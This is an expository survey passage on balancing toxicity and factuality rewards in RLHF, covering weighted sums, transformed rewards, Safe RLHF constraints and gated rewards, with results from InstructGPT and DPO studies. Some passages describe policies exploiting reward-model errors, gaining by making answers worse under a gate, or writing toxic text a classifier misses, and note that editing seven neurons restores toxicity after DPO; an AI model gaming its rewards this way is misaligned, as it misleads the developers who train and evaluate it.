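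A policy trained on overall preferences can improve in one respect and get worse in another. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, such a policy made far fewer factual errors than the SFT model but wrote more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text.

### A weighted sum

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

$$r = w_{\text{tox}}\, r_{\text{tox}} + w_{\text{fact}}\, r_{\text{fact}}$$

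Here a higher toxicity reward means a less toxic response. The appropriate weight for each reward depends on the scale of its scores, since doubling every factuality score has the same effect as doubling the factuality weight. Developers therefore usually choose weights by training several policies with different weights and comparing them.

Wu and colleagues used a weighted sum of three rewards to train T5-large, a Google language model, to answer questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked the errors in the SFT model's answers, and the researchers trained a reward model for each type of error:

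- **Relevance:** +1 for each part of a sentence without irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, and −1 for each part with it. The weight was 0.3.
- **Factuality:** +1 for each sentence without incorrect or unverifiable claims, and −1 for each sentence with them. The weight was 0.5.
- **Completeness:** one score for the whole answer. The weight was 0.3.

They then changed only the relevance weight.

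| Relevance weight | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

Factuality rose by 10 percentage points even though the factuality weight stayed the same. Suppose an answer includes a true background sentence, and the relevance model rejects both halves of it. With a relevance weight of 0.4, the sentence's reward is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so leaving it out raises the total reward. With a weight of 0.2, its reward is 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, so including it raises the total. Answers were 46% longer at the lowest relevance weight than at the highest, and they drew more heavily on the passages, which made them more accurate. A toxicity reward could also change factuality indirectly.

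Removing the factuality reward made the policy less accurate than it had been before reinforcement learning. On the development questions, the share of sentences judged factual was 73.5% for the SFT model, 82.5% after training with all three rewards and 64.0% without the factuality reward. The policy trained without that reward had learned to answer directly instead of using the passages. A policy trained only to be less toxic could also lose accuracy if its reward favors a style of answer with more errors.

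These measurements came from the reward models themselves, but human annotators also found fewer factual errors after training with three rewards than after training on overall preferences. They preferred the three-reward policy's answers in 30.5% of comparisons, preferred the other policy's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties.

A weighted sum lets a very good score on one quality make up for a bad score on another. In this invented example, both weights are 1, and the last column uses a transformation explained below.

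| Response | Factuality | Non-toxicity | Plain sum | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but insulting | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.36 |
| Acceptable on both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.74 |
| Polite but false | −1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.36 |

No choice of weights makes the acceptable response score higher than both the insulting response and the false one. If factuality has weight *w* and non-toxicity has weight 1 − *w*, the acceptable response always scores 0.8. It scores higher than the insulting response only if *w* is below 0.45, and higher than the false one only if *w* is above 0.55.

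### Transforming the scores before adding them

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve this problem by passing each score through a log-sigmoid function before adding:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The reference value for each quality is the score of a response that is good enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid gives the probability that people would prefer the new response to that reference. Adding the logarithms of the two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If people judge the two qualities independently, that product is the probability that the response is good on both.

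With both references at 0, the insulting response in the table has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, which multiply to 0.26. The acceptable response has a probability of 0.69 for each quality, and the product is 0.48, so it now ranks first.

The transformation also changes how much a small improvement raises the combined reward. The slope of the log-sigmoid is 0.05 at a score of 3.0 and 0.73 at −1.0, so for the insulting response, a slight reduction in toxicity raises the reward about 15 times as much as an equal gain in factuality. In a plain sum, the two would raise it equally. Because increasing an already high score adds little reward, the policy also has less incentive to exploit a reward model's errors.

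The references are necessary because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. This constant has no effect on training with a plain sum, but it changes the result of a log-sigmoid. When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained for helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw scores, and subtracting a reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference.

Reference scores, rather than weights, set the balance between the two rewards. If the factuality reference is lower, responses pass it easily and training concentrates on reducing toxicity. For harmlessness, the researchers used the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. This wouldn't work for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. A factuality reward would probably need sampled references too, because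 a refusal makes no claims to check.

They tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, which they hadn't used in training, scored it above the SFT model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums at every level of KL divergence. Policies trained with weighted sums usually lost on one of the two qualities, and they deteriorated as they moved far from the SFT model.

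The experiment didn't include factuality, where the assumption of independent judgments may be weaker. For example, a false claim about an ethnic group may seem hateful partly because it is false.

### Setting a limit on toxicity

A developer may prefer to set a maximum level of toxicity and then make responses as accurate as possible within it. Dai and colleagues used this kind of constraint in Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on harmfulness comparisons. It then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

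A limit requires a cost score with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone can't provide. Crowdworkers therefore also labeled each response safe or unsafe, and the cost model's loss uses both kinds of data. If response 1 is more harmful than response 2, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(C_1 - C_2) - \log \sigma(s_1 C_1) - \log \sigma(s_2 C_2)$$

where *C* is the cost and *s* is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two push unsafe responses above 0 and safe ones below it.

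Training then solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[ -J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta) \big]$$

where *J*_R is the average reward and *J*_C is the average cost plus a margin that sets how strict the limit is. The multiplier λ is the weight on the cost, and it changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives the update as

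$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

with α as a learning rate. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and *J*_C is 2, the policy is over the limit and λ rises to 1.22. If *J*_C is −2, the policy is within the limit and λ falls to 0.82. According to *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the combined loss is divided by 1 + λ, so the cost makes up half the total weight when λ is 1 and 80% when λ is 4. Safe RLHF is therefore a weighted sum that adjusts its own weight.

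Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

They also ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. These gains came from new data as well as the constraint. The researchers collected new comparisons in each round and, from the second round, added prompts that had produced harmful responses.

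Dai and colleagues found that harmlessness improved much less when they used a safety classifier's output as the cost than when they used their cost model. Many toxicity rewards come from a classifier such as Perspective, so a developer might need to collect toxicity comparisons as well.

The limit also applies only to the average cost. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which meets a limit of 0 even though one response is extremely harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

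### Making one reward depend on another

*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical language model trained with a factuality penalty that applies fully only to responses that already do well on other criteria. A language model grades each response against a list of these criteria, giving a task score from 0 to 1. A second system splits the response into claims and searches medical sources for evidence. The factuality score is the negative of the share of claims that the evidence refutes or leaves uncertain, with more weight on claims central to the response. The system merges paraphrases before scoring, so the medical model can't reduce the penalty for an error by repeating a true claim in different words.

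The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \sigma\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right) R_{\text{fact}}$$

The sigmoid acts as a gate that opens as the task score rises from 0.75 to 0.95. The table shows its effect on responses with a factuality score of −0.2.

| Task score | Share of penalty applied | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1% | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 8% | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 0.75 |
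| 0.90 | 92% | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 99% | 0.75 |

The gate lets a policy learn the task before it has to avoid unsupported claims, but it also means a policy could gain by making a flawed answer slightly worse. For example, with 20% of claims unsupported in both, a response with a task score of 0.90 earns less than one with a score of 0.80. This happens whenever the weighted share of unsupported claims is above 8%.

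In the final model, factuality training reduced refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate experiment, the new method and a fixed penalty both lowered the hallucination rate to about 3.5%, but the fixed penalty severely reduced the HealthBench score. The new method also counted claims differently, so the gate may not be the only reason for the difference.

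Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, use a gate in the opposite direction. Their policy earns a reward for good writing only if its response contains no detected hallucinations, which here means text that the source documents don't support:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{writing}} & \text{if no hallucination is detected} \\ -\dfrac{\text{length of hallucinated text}}{\text{length of response}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

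One reward model supplies both signals. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to mark passages that people had annotated as hallucinated and to predict which of two pieces of writing people preferred. Compared with training on hallucinations alone, training on both tasks lowered the F1 score for detecting hallucinated responses only slightly, from 78.41% to 78.08%, and raised accuracy on a separate test of general preferences from 57.31% to 59.91%.

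They then trained another Qwen3-4B model as the policy.

| Training | Hallucinated summaries (%) | Hallucinated answers (%) | Creative writing score (%) | General score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Equal-weight average | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
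| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training on either reward alone made the other quality worse, except that the writing reward slightly reduced hallucinated answers. HARPO did much better than the equal-weight average on summaries and the general score, and slightly worse on the other two measures.

However, HARPO also changed the order of the training data, moving from mostly creative prompts to mostly factual ones. When Yu and colleagues kept the gate but mixed the prompts randomly, 4.09% of summaries and 1.17% of answers contained hallucinations, and the creative writing score was 23.65%. All three results are worse than with the equal-weight average. Reversing HARPO's order raised the writing score to 34.30% but also raised the rate of hallucinated summaries to 9.64%. The gate alone therefore doesn't explain HARPO's results. The researchers ran each experiment once, and they measured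 hallucinations with the same reward model they used to train the policy.

A developer could use the same kind of gate for toxicity, giving a factuality reward only to responses that a classifier does not flag as toxic. As long as the factuality reward was never negative, no flagged response could outscore an unflagged one. But a strict gate would magnify the classifier's errors. Perspective is biased against text that mentions minority identities, so accurate answers about those groups could lose their entire factuality reward.

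### Training for both at once

A polite refusal can score well on both the toxicity reward and the factuality reward while telling the user nothing. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained only against hallucinations wrote shorter responses, and its general score fell by half. A combined reward therefore needs a third part that rewards useful answers, such as Wu and colleagues' completeness reward or the rewards for detail and relevance used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

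Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue model, comes closest to training for all three. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022) started with a 70-billion-parameter model and collected two kinds of human judgment. In one task, people chose the best of several responses. In the other, they tried to make the model break a specific rule and then reported whether it had. The 23 rules included bans on threats, harmful stereotypes and financial advice.

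The researchers trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning, using reward models that predicted people's preferences and a separate one that predicted rule violations. Sparrow could also search Google and show a passage next to its answer, so people could check a claim before choosing a response.

When Sparrow gave evidence with an answer, people judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. Sparrow broke its rules in 8% of conversations when people tried to make it do so. People also preferred its responses to those of the original model with a written prompt. Glaese and colleagues found that training could increase some social biases even as the model followed its rules better.

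These results don't show how a toxicity reward and a factuality reward affect each other. The 8% figure covers toxicity together with unrelated rules, such as the one on financial advice. An answer can also match its cited passage and still be false. Among the other systems, Safe RLHF has no separate factuality reward, and Baichuan-M3 and HARPO have no toxicity reward. Wu and colleagues trained for toxicity and factuality in separate experiments with different models, and they suggested combining toxicity detection with fact-checking in future work.

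## Evidence on toxicity

Toxicity falls substantially when the reward or the preference pairs target toxicity itself. Training on general preference rankings has reduced it much less, and in one careful experiment hardly at all. InstructGPT is an intermediate case, since it was less toxic than GPT-3 only when asked to be.

### InstructGPT's toxicity test

Ouyang and colleagues had their models complete 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts under three conditions. In one, the model saw only the unfinished sentence. In the other two, an instruction before the sentence asked for either a "polite, respectful, and unbiased" completion or "maximally biased and offensive language". The program always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt had one completion per condition. Perspective then scored the completions of the 175-billion-parameter models as follows.

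| Model | No instruction | Asked to be respectful | Asked to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| SFT | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| PPO without the pretraining term | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

These averages are higher than a standard sample would give, because the researchers drew prompts evenly from all levels of toxicity.

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it had an average toxicity score 16% below GPT-3's. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs, but this applies only when it is asked to be respectful. When asked to be offensive, InstructGPT scored 40% higher than GPT-3, and the 6-billion-parameter version scored almost twice as high as a GPT-3 model of the same size.

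The simplest explanation is that training taught the model to follow instructions, including instructions about tone. Asking GPT-3 to be respectful hardly changed its score, while InstructGPT's score differed by 0.2 between the two requests. This explanation is consistent with the training rankings, which put helpfulness above harmlessness, so an offensive response could rank highly if the user had asked for one.

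Contractors also rated the toxicity of completions that GPT-3, the SFT model and InstructGPT wrote for 1,729 prompts, with and without the respectful instruction. Like Perspective, the contractors scored InstructGPT as less toxic than GPT-3 with the instruction and about equally toxic without it. They also rated every model as less toxic than they would expect given the prompts.

The SFT model was the least toxic in these human ratings, but it had the lowest continuity rating, and contractors liked its completions least. Its low toxicity is therefore weak evidence that imitation works better than reinforcement learning.

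### General preferences can leave toxicity unchanged

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested general preference data on open models, namely Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The data consisted of about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The researchers first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then trained one copy of the SFT model with PPO and another with DPO. The reward model for PPO predicted 69% of held-out preferences correctly.

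The toxicity test used about 1,200 prompts that easily draw toxic continuations and another 1,200 harmless ones. The researchers used a system prompt, a general instruction placed before the conversation, to tell the model either to follow human morals or to prefer rude language. For each prompt, they generated five continuations and kept the highest Perspective score.

For all four combinations of prompts, toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible, varied from model to model, and was often within the error bars.

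Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. The preferred responses had an average Perspective score of 0.13, compared with 0.18 for the rejected ones, and 5.7% of them scored above 0.5, compared with 8.6%. SFT imitates every preferred response, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO learn from the comparison between the two responses, and they push toxicity down because the rejected one is more toxic on average. This effect may not be larger than that of SFT.

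A toxic response can easily be the preferred one in a comparison, because some of the crowdworkers who produced this data were trying to provoke the model. If both of the model's responses were insulting, the milder one became a training example for SFT.

This account is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by removing the toxic preferred responses and training again. To avoid retraining, they used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test case would change if one training example had more weight. The estimates can help identify which examples to remove, but not how much less toxic a policy trained without them would be.

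Weak training alone may not explain the toxicity results, because other behavior did change. Averaged over the four models, the share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognize as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO, while truthfulness got worse. The reason to suspect weak training is that the two largest models had a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, almost 500 times lower than the one OpenAI used for SFT on its 6-billion-parameter model.

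The policies' continuations also became more predictable. For Llama-7B, average perplexity fell from 6.38 to 5.72 after PPO. When five continuations of a prompt are more alike, the most toxic one tends to be closer to the average. This alone could lower the highest score a little, so a real improvement would probably have shown up in the metric.

### Rewards from a toxicity classifier

Developers can skip rankings and take the reward from a toxicity classifier. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) did this in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, using the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). They trained the classifier on about 1.4 million online comments that people had labeled toxic or nontoxic. They then used PPO to train GPT-2, with a positive reward for nontoxic continuations and a negative reward for toxic ones.

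In the test, the policy generated 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 2,000 toxic and 2,000 nontoxic prompts. The table gives expected maximum toxicity ("highest score") and toxicity probability ("any toxic"), both measured with Perspective.

| Model | Toxic prompts: highest score | Toxic prompts: any toxic | Nontoxic prompts: highest score | Nontoxic prompts: any toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
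| GPT-2 | 0.642 | 70.0% | 0.357 | 23.4% |
| GPT-2 after more pretraining on nontoxic text | 0.487 | 45.4% | 0.287 | 13.9% |
| GPT-2 after PPO | 0.174 | 4.0% | 0.118 | 0.5% |

This is a far larger effect than InstructGPT's, and it didn't depend on asking the model to be polite.

To keep the text fluent, Faal and colleagues added a KL penalty and adjusted its coefficient during training. The coefficient rose by up to 1% per update when the policy's divergence from the original GPT-2 exceeded a target of 18, and fell when the divergence was below the target. This target allowed the policy to change a lot. Over 20 tokens, a divergence of 18 is 0.9 per token, which means the policy's tokens were typically about 2.5 times as likely as under GPT-2.

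The model's text stayed about as predictable as GPT-2's in most cases. On prompts about gender and race, the perplexity of its continuations was within 10% of GPT-2's for all six groups. On prompts about religion, perplexity rose from 71.18 to 95.06.

Without the penalty, the text became repetitive. After the words "I see a Black woman with", the policy generated "a positive influence on the relationship with the relationship with the relationship" and kept repeating the phrase. For other prompts, it repeated a single word fragment, producing text that contained little that the classifier would penalize.

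Wu and colleagues used a larger GPT-2 to compare their sentence-level Perspective reward with GeDi and DExperts, two methods that use additional language models to steer GPT-2's choice of each token instead of training it further. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without changes | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
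| PPO, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

PPO reduced toxicity more than either comparison method and did far less damage to fluency. The variety of word sequences in the output also stayed almost the same, so the policy hadn't just learned to repeat a few safe phrases. However, DExperts is a less reliable baseline, because in the experiment by Faal and colleagues its highest toxicity score on toxic prompts was slightly worse than GPT-2's.

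Unlike a reward model trained on overall rankings, a toxicity classifier scores only toxicity, and it can give every response to a prompt a bad score.

But these results may partly reflect models learning to write toxic text that the classifier misses. Wu and colleagues used the same classifier for training and testing. Faal and colleagues trained a separate classifier from the one they tested with, Perspective, but they trained it on comments published by Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, so the two classifiers probably share some mistakes. Neither group had people check the toxicity of the output.

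### Preference pairs that differ in toxicity

Preference training can also reduce toxicity sharply if responses are ranked by toxicity. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built 24,576 pairs of responses, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred response was GPT-2 medium's ordinary continuation, and the rejected response came from the same model steered toward toxic text by a classifier. No person ranked the responses, because the way each one was generated determined which was preferred.

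The researchers then trained GPT-2 medium with DPO and stopped after about 6,000 pairs, when the loss stopped improving. They tested it on the 1,199 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that draw the most toxic continuations. The average toxicity score from Perspective fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) built pairs by the same method for GPT-2 medium and three newer models, but scored toxicity with Detoxify instead of Perspective. The table shows their results as ordinary perplexity, converted from the logarithms they reported.

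| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Perplexity before DPO | Perplexity after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 21.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 100 | 172 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 7.0 | 14.7 |

Toxicity fell by 50% to 62%. The toxicity classifiers Perspective and Detoxify gave the trained GPT-2 medium nearly the same score, so the improvement doesn't depend on one classifier, although both were trained on Jigsaw's data.

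The loss of fluency was larger than it looks in logarithms. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text more than doubled, from 7.0 to 14.7, which means it became worse at predicting ordinary text. A second measure, the word-by-word overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the originals, barely changed.

These results help explain the negligible change found by Li and colleagues. Both groups used DPO, models of up to 7 or 8 billion parameters and the most provocative part of RealToxicityPrompts. The experiments differ in several ways, including the SFT stage, but most obviously in their preference pairs. Li and colleagues used general preferences, with toxic text among both the preferred and the rejected responses, while the other group paired ordinary text with deliberately toxic text. Safe RLHF's large drop in harmful responses also came from comparisons in which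 people judged only harm.

### What changes inside the model

A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list. In GPT-2 medium the list has 1,024 numbers and there are 24 layers. Part of each layer is a block of 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector *k*, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vector *v*, which it adds to the list *x*:

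$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The function *f* leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero. The result, *m*, is the neuron's activation. Some value vectors make particular words more likely.

To find neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the numbers in GPT-2's final layer, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights. Many of the closest matches promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final layer lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 without further training of GPT-2.

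DPO left these vectors practically unchanged. It made tiny adjustments to weights throughout the network, which together shifted *x* so that the toxic neurons became less active. Suppose *k*·*x* is 1.0 for a toxic neuron before DPO, which gives an activation of 0.84. If DPO shifts *x* enough to reduce *k*·*x* to 0.2, the activation falls to 0.12, and the neuron adds much less of its toxic vector.

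If toxicity is only dormant, it should be easy to bring back. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10. In the example, that would raise *k*·*x* from 0.2 to 2 and the activation to 1.95. The trained model's toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and its perplexity hardly changed. Anyone with access to the weights could therefore undo the training's effect on toxicity by editing seven of the model's almost 100,000 neurons.

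Yang and colleagues dispute part of this explanation. In each original model, they fixed the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons at their average values after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons caused DPO's reduction in toxicity, this change should have produced most of that reduction. It produced only 24% of it in GPT-2 medium, the model on which researchers developed the explanation, and less in the others (17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B).

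The rest came from small changes across all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them moved the model's state away from the toxic direction after DPO, and the others moved it the opposite way, which left a modest net reduction. The neurons that helped became less active if their value vectors pointed toward toxicity and more active if those vectors pointed away from it.

When Yang and colleagues copied the new activations of all the helpful neurons into the original models, toxicity fell below DPO's level in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in the other two models. The test is somewhat biased toward their explanation because it leaves out the neurons whose activations shifted toward toxicity. Copying the activations also made continuations of Wikipedia sentences less similar to the originals.

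The researchers then edited activations without any training, according to whether each neuron pointed toward or away from toxicity. One setting gave Llama-3.1-8B the same toxicity score as DPO, 0.241, with a perplexity of 7.1, compared with 14.7 after DPO. However, it reduced the overlap with Wikipedia text from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO reduced it only to 0.221.

Both groups found that DPO barely changes the weights, which suggests that the ability to write toxic text remains after training. This is consistent with InstructGPT producing offensive text when asked, although OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO and neither group examined it.

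### Other languages and current models

All of these toxicity tests used English prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions in French even though nearly all of its training data was in English, so some effects of RLHF carry over between languages. They didn't measure whether its toxicity changed in French. That could depend on how many of the same neurons a model uses for both languages. If the same neurons promote insults in English and French, making them less active should reduce insults in both.

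The newest models in these experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, date from 2024, and the researchers started from versions trained only to predict text. The models' scores show how much preference training can change a model, but they are weak evidence of how toxic an assistant released in 2026 is, because that assistant has been through many more stages of training.

More recent experiments also often measure faults other than toxic language. *CleanRM*, for example, tested its 2026 policies on harmful requests. A model that politely explained how to rob a bank would fail that test but could get a very low toxicity score from Perspective. Perspective's closure will stop researchers from running the older tests on new models with the same classifier.

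### Bias against dialects and minority groups

A policy trained on a toxicity classifier's scores picks up the classifier's biases, such as Perspective's bias against dialects and minority identities. Suppose two harmless sentences are equally likely before training, but the classifier gives one a toxicity score of 0.1 and the other 0.4 because it mentions that someone is Muslim. If the reward is 1 minus the score and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the optimal policy makes the first sentence *e*³, or about 20, times as likely as the second. A modest error in the classifier can therefore remove most mentions of a group from the policy's output.

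Faal and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 that found this kind of harm in earlier methods of reducing toxicity. Xu, Pathak and colleagues found that the methods made language models less useful for text written by marginalized groups, and Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found that the methods reduced models' coverage of those groups and their dialects. Stronger measures against toxicity made the bias worse.

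To help their classifier distinguish a mention of a group from an attack on one, Faal and colleagues trained it to identify any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation mentioned in a comment, as well as the type of toxicity. It caught 90% of toxic comments, and 89% of the comments it flagged were toxic. The figures for a classifier trained only on toxicity were 71% and 83%.

The policy trained with this reward was less toxic on prompts about every group tested. The average highest toxicity score fell from 0.499 to 0.220 for prompts about African Americans and from 0.462 to 0.214 for prompts about European Americans, which shrank the gap between the two groups from 0.037 to 0.006. The policy still produced at least one toxic continuation for 3.4% of prompts about Asian Americans, slightly more than the 1.8% for the other two groups.

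It isn't clear that the extra training tasks closed the gap. The researchers didn't train a second policy with the ordinary classifier for comparison, and any policy that is rarely toxic can show only small differences between groups. Perspective also scored the results, so its bias may have inflated the gap before training. The prompts were about these groups, so the test doesn't show whether the policy could still write or understand their dialects.

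Training with rewards learned from human rankings did not make InstructGPT measurably less biased than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues tested both models on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences that differ in the group they describe. They measured bias by the entropy of the model's choice, which is 1 if it finds both sentences equally likely and 0 if it is certain of one. InstructGPT scored 0.413 and GPT-3 scored 0.410. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT scored 0.243, so the instruction that reduced its toxicity also made it favor one sentence more strongly. The researchers found no clear pattern in which sentences it favored, and it seemed to become more certain whether or not a sentence contained a stereotype.

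Li and colleagues found a much larger change when they asked their models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups. Agreement rose from under 40% before training to over 80% after PPO or DPO, and most of the increase came from SFT. The researchers suggest that general preference data, especially the helpfulness comparisons, makes models more likely to agree with whatever a user claims. Toxicity scores probably wouldn't reflect this, because a model can endorse a hateful statement with a polite "Yes".

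## What general preference rankings do to factuality

Training on rankings of overall quality made InstructGPT more truthful than GPT-3, but a later experiment on smaller open models had the opposite result. People tend to prefer true answers, but also answers that sound confident or agree with the user. They can't reward accuracy they don't have the time or means to check.

### InstructGPT's gains

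On tasks where the prompt supplied the facts, such as summarizing a document, contractors found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. Most of the test prompts came from customers using earlier InstructGPT models, and Ouyang and colleagues say this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

The InstructGPT paper reports in its summary that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but calls the gain "small but significant" in its results section. The gain varied with model size and training method. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative when the prompt contained six example questions with answers.

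| Model | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| PPO without the pretraining term | 52.4 | 57.4 | 75.2 |
| InstructGPT | 28.5 | 46.4 | 68.9 |

At the largest size, InstructGPT scored 2.7 times as high as GPT-3. The gap was much smaller (31.5% against 24.2%) when the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

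Nearly all of the largest model's gain in answers that were both truthful and informative came from reinforcement learning. SFT raised the share of truthful answers from 28.4% to 51.5%, but almost half of those truthful answers were uninformative. After reinforcement learning, 71.2% of InstructGPT's answers were truthful, and nearly all of those were also informative. This fits the contractors' instructions to put helpfulness first, since evasive answers are unhelpful.

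The results section reports one exception: the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3. In the detailed results for this prompt, it did worse only on truthfulness on its own, at 29.7% against 31.2%. Without the pretraining term, the same-sized model was truthful 54.6% of the time, so the term seems to have cancelled the improvement. This may be because the term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text, which contains many of the popular falsehoods in TruthfulQA, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't test this.

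GPT-3 is also an easy baseline to beat, since TruthfulQA's creators chose many of the questions because GPT-3 answered them wrongly. But InstructGPT's advantage was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the other questions. It is unclear who marked the answers, because the results section says human evaluators did and the appendix says specially trained models did.

InstructGPT still accepted some false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about the benefits. The researchers suspect this happened because too few training prompts contained a false premise.

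### Losses in smaller open models

Li and colleagues tested the four open models from their toxicity experiment on TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and the two algorithms, PPO and DPO, and SFT caused most of the drop. The 25% appears to be a relative change, because the researchers calculate their other main figures that way. If so, a model that had answered 40% of the questions correctly would answer 30% correctly afterward.

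InstructGPT was tested on answers it wrote itself, while Li and colleagues had each model choose from four or five options. Random guessing would score 20% to 25% on the multiple-choice test, so a weak model has little accuracy to lose. Training on conversations might also make a model worse at choosing from a list without changing the answers it would write itself. Tests of written answers match human judgments of truth more closely, so InstructGPT's result deserves more weight as a measure of truthfulness.

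The training data also differed. OpenAI's contractors wrote the examples for InstructGPT's SFT stage, while Li and colleagues' models imitated the preferred responses in Anthropic's comparisons, and those responses were written by a language model. Some of them were probably false, just as some were toxic. This could explain why SFT caused most of the damage, but the researchers didn't try SFT on more accurate examples.

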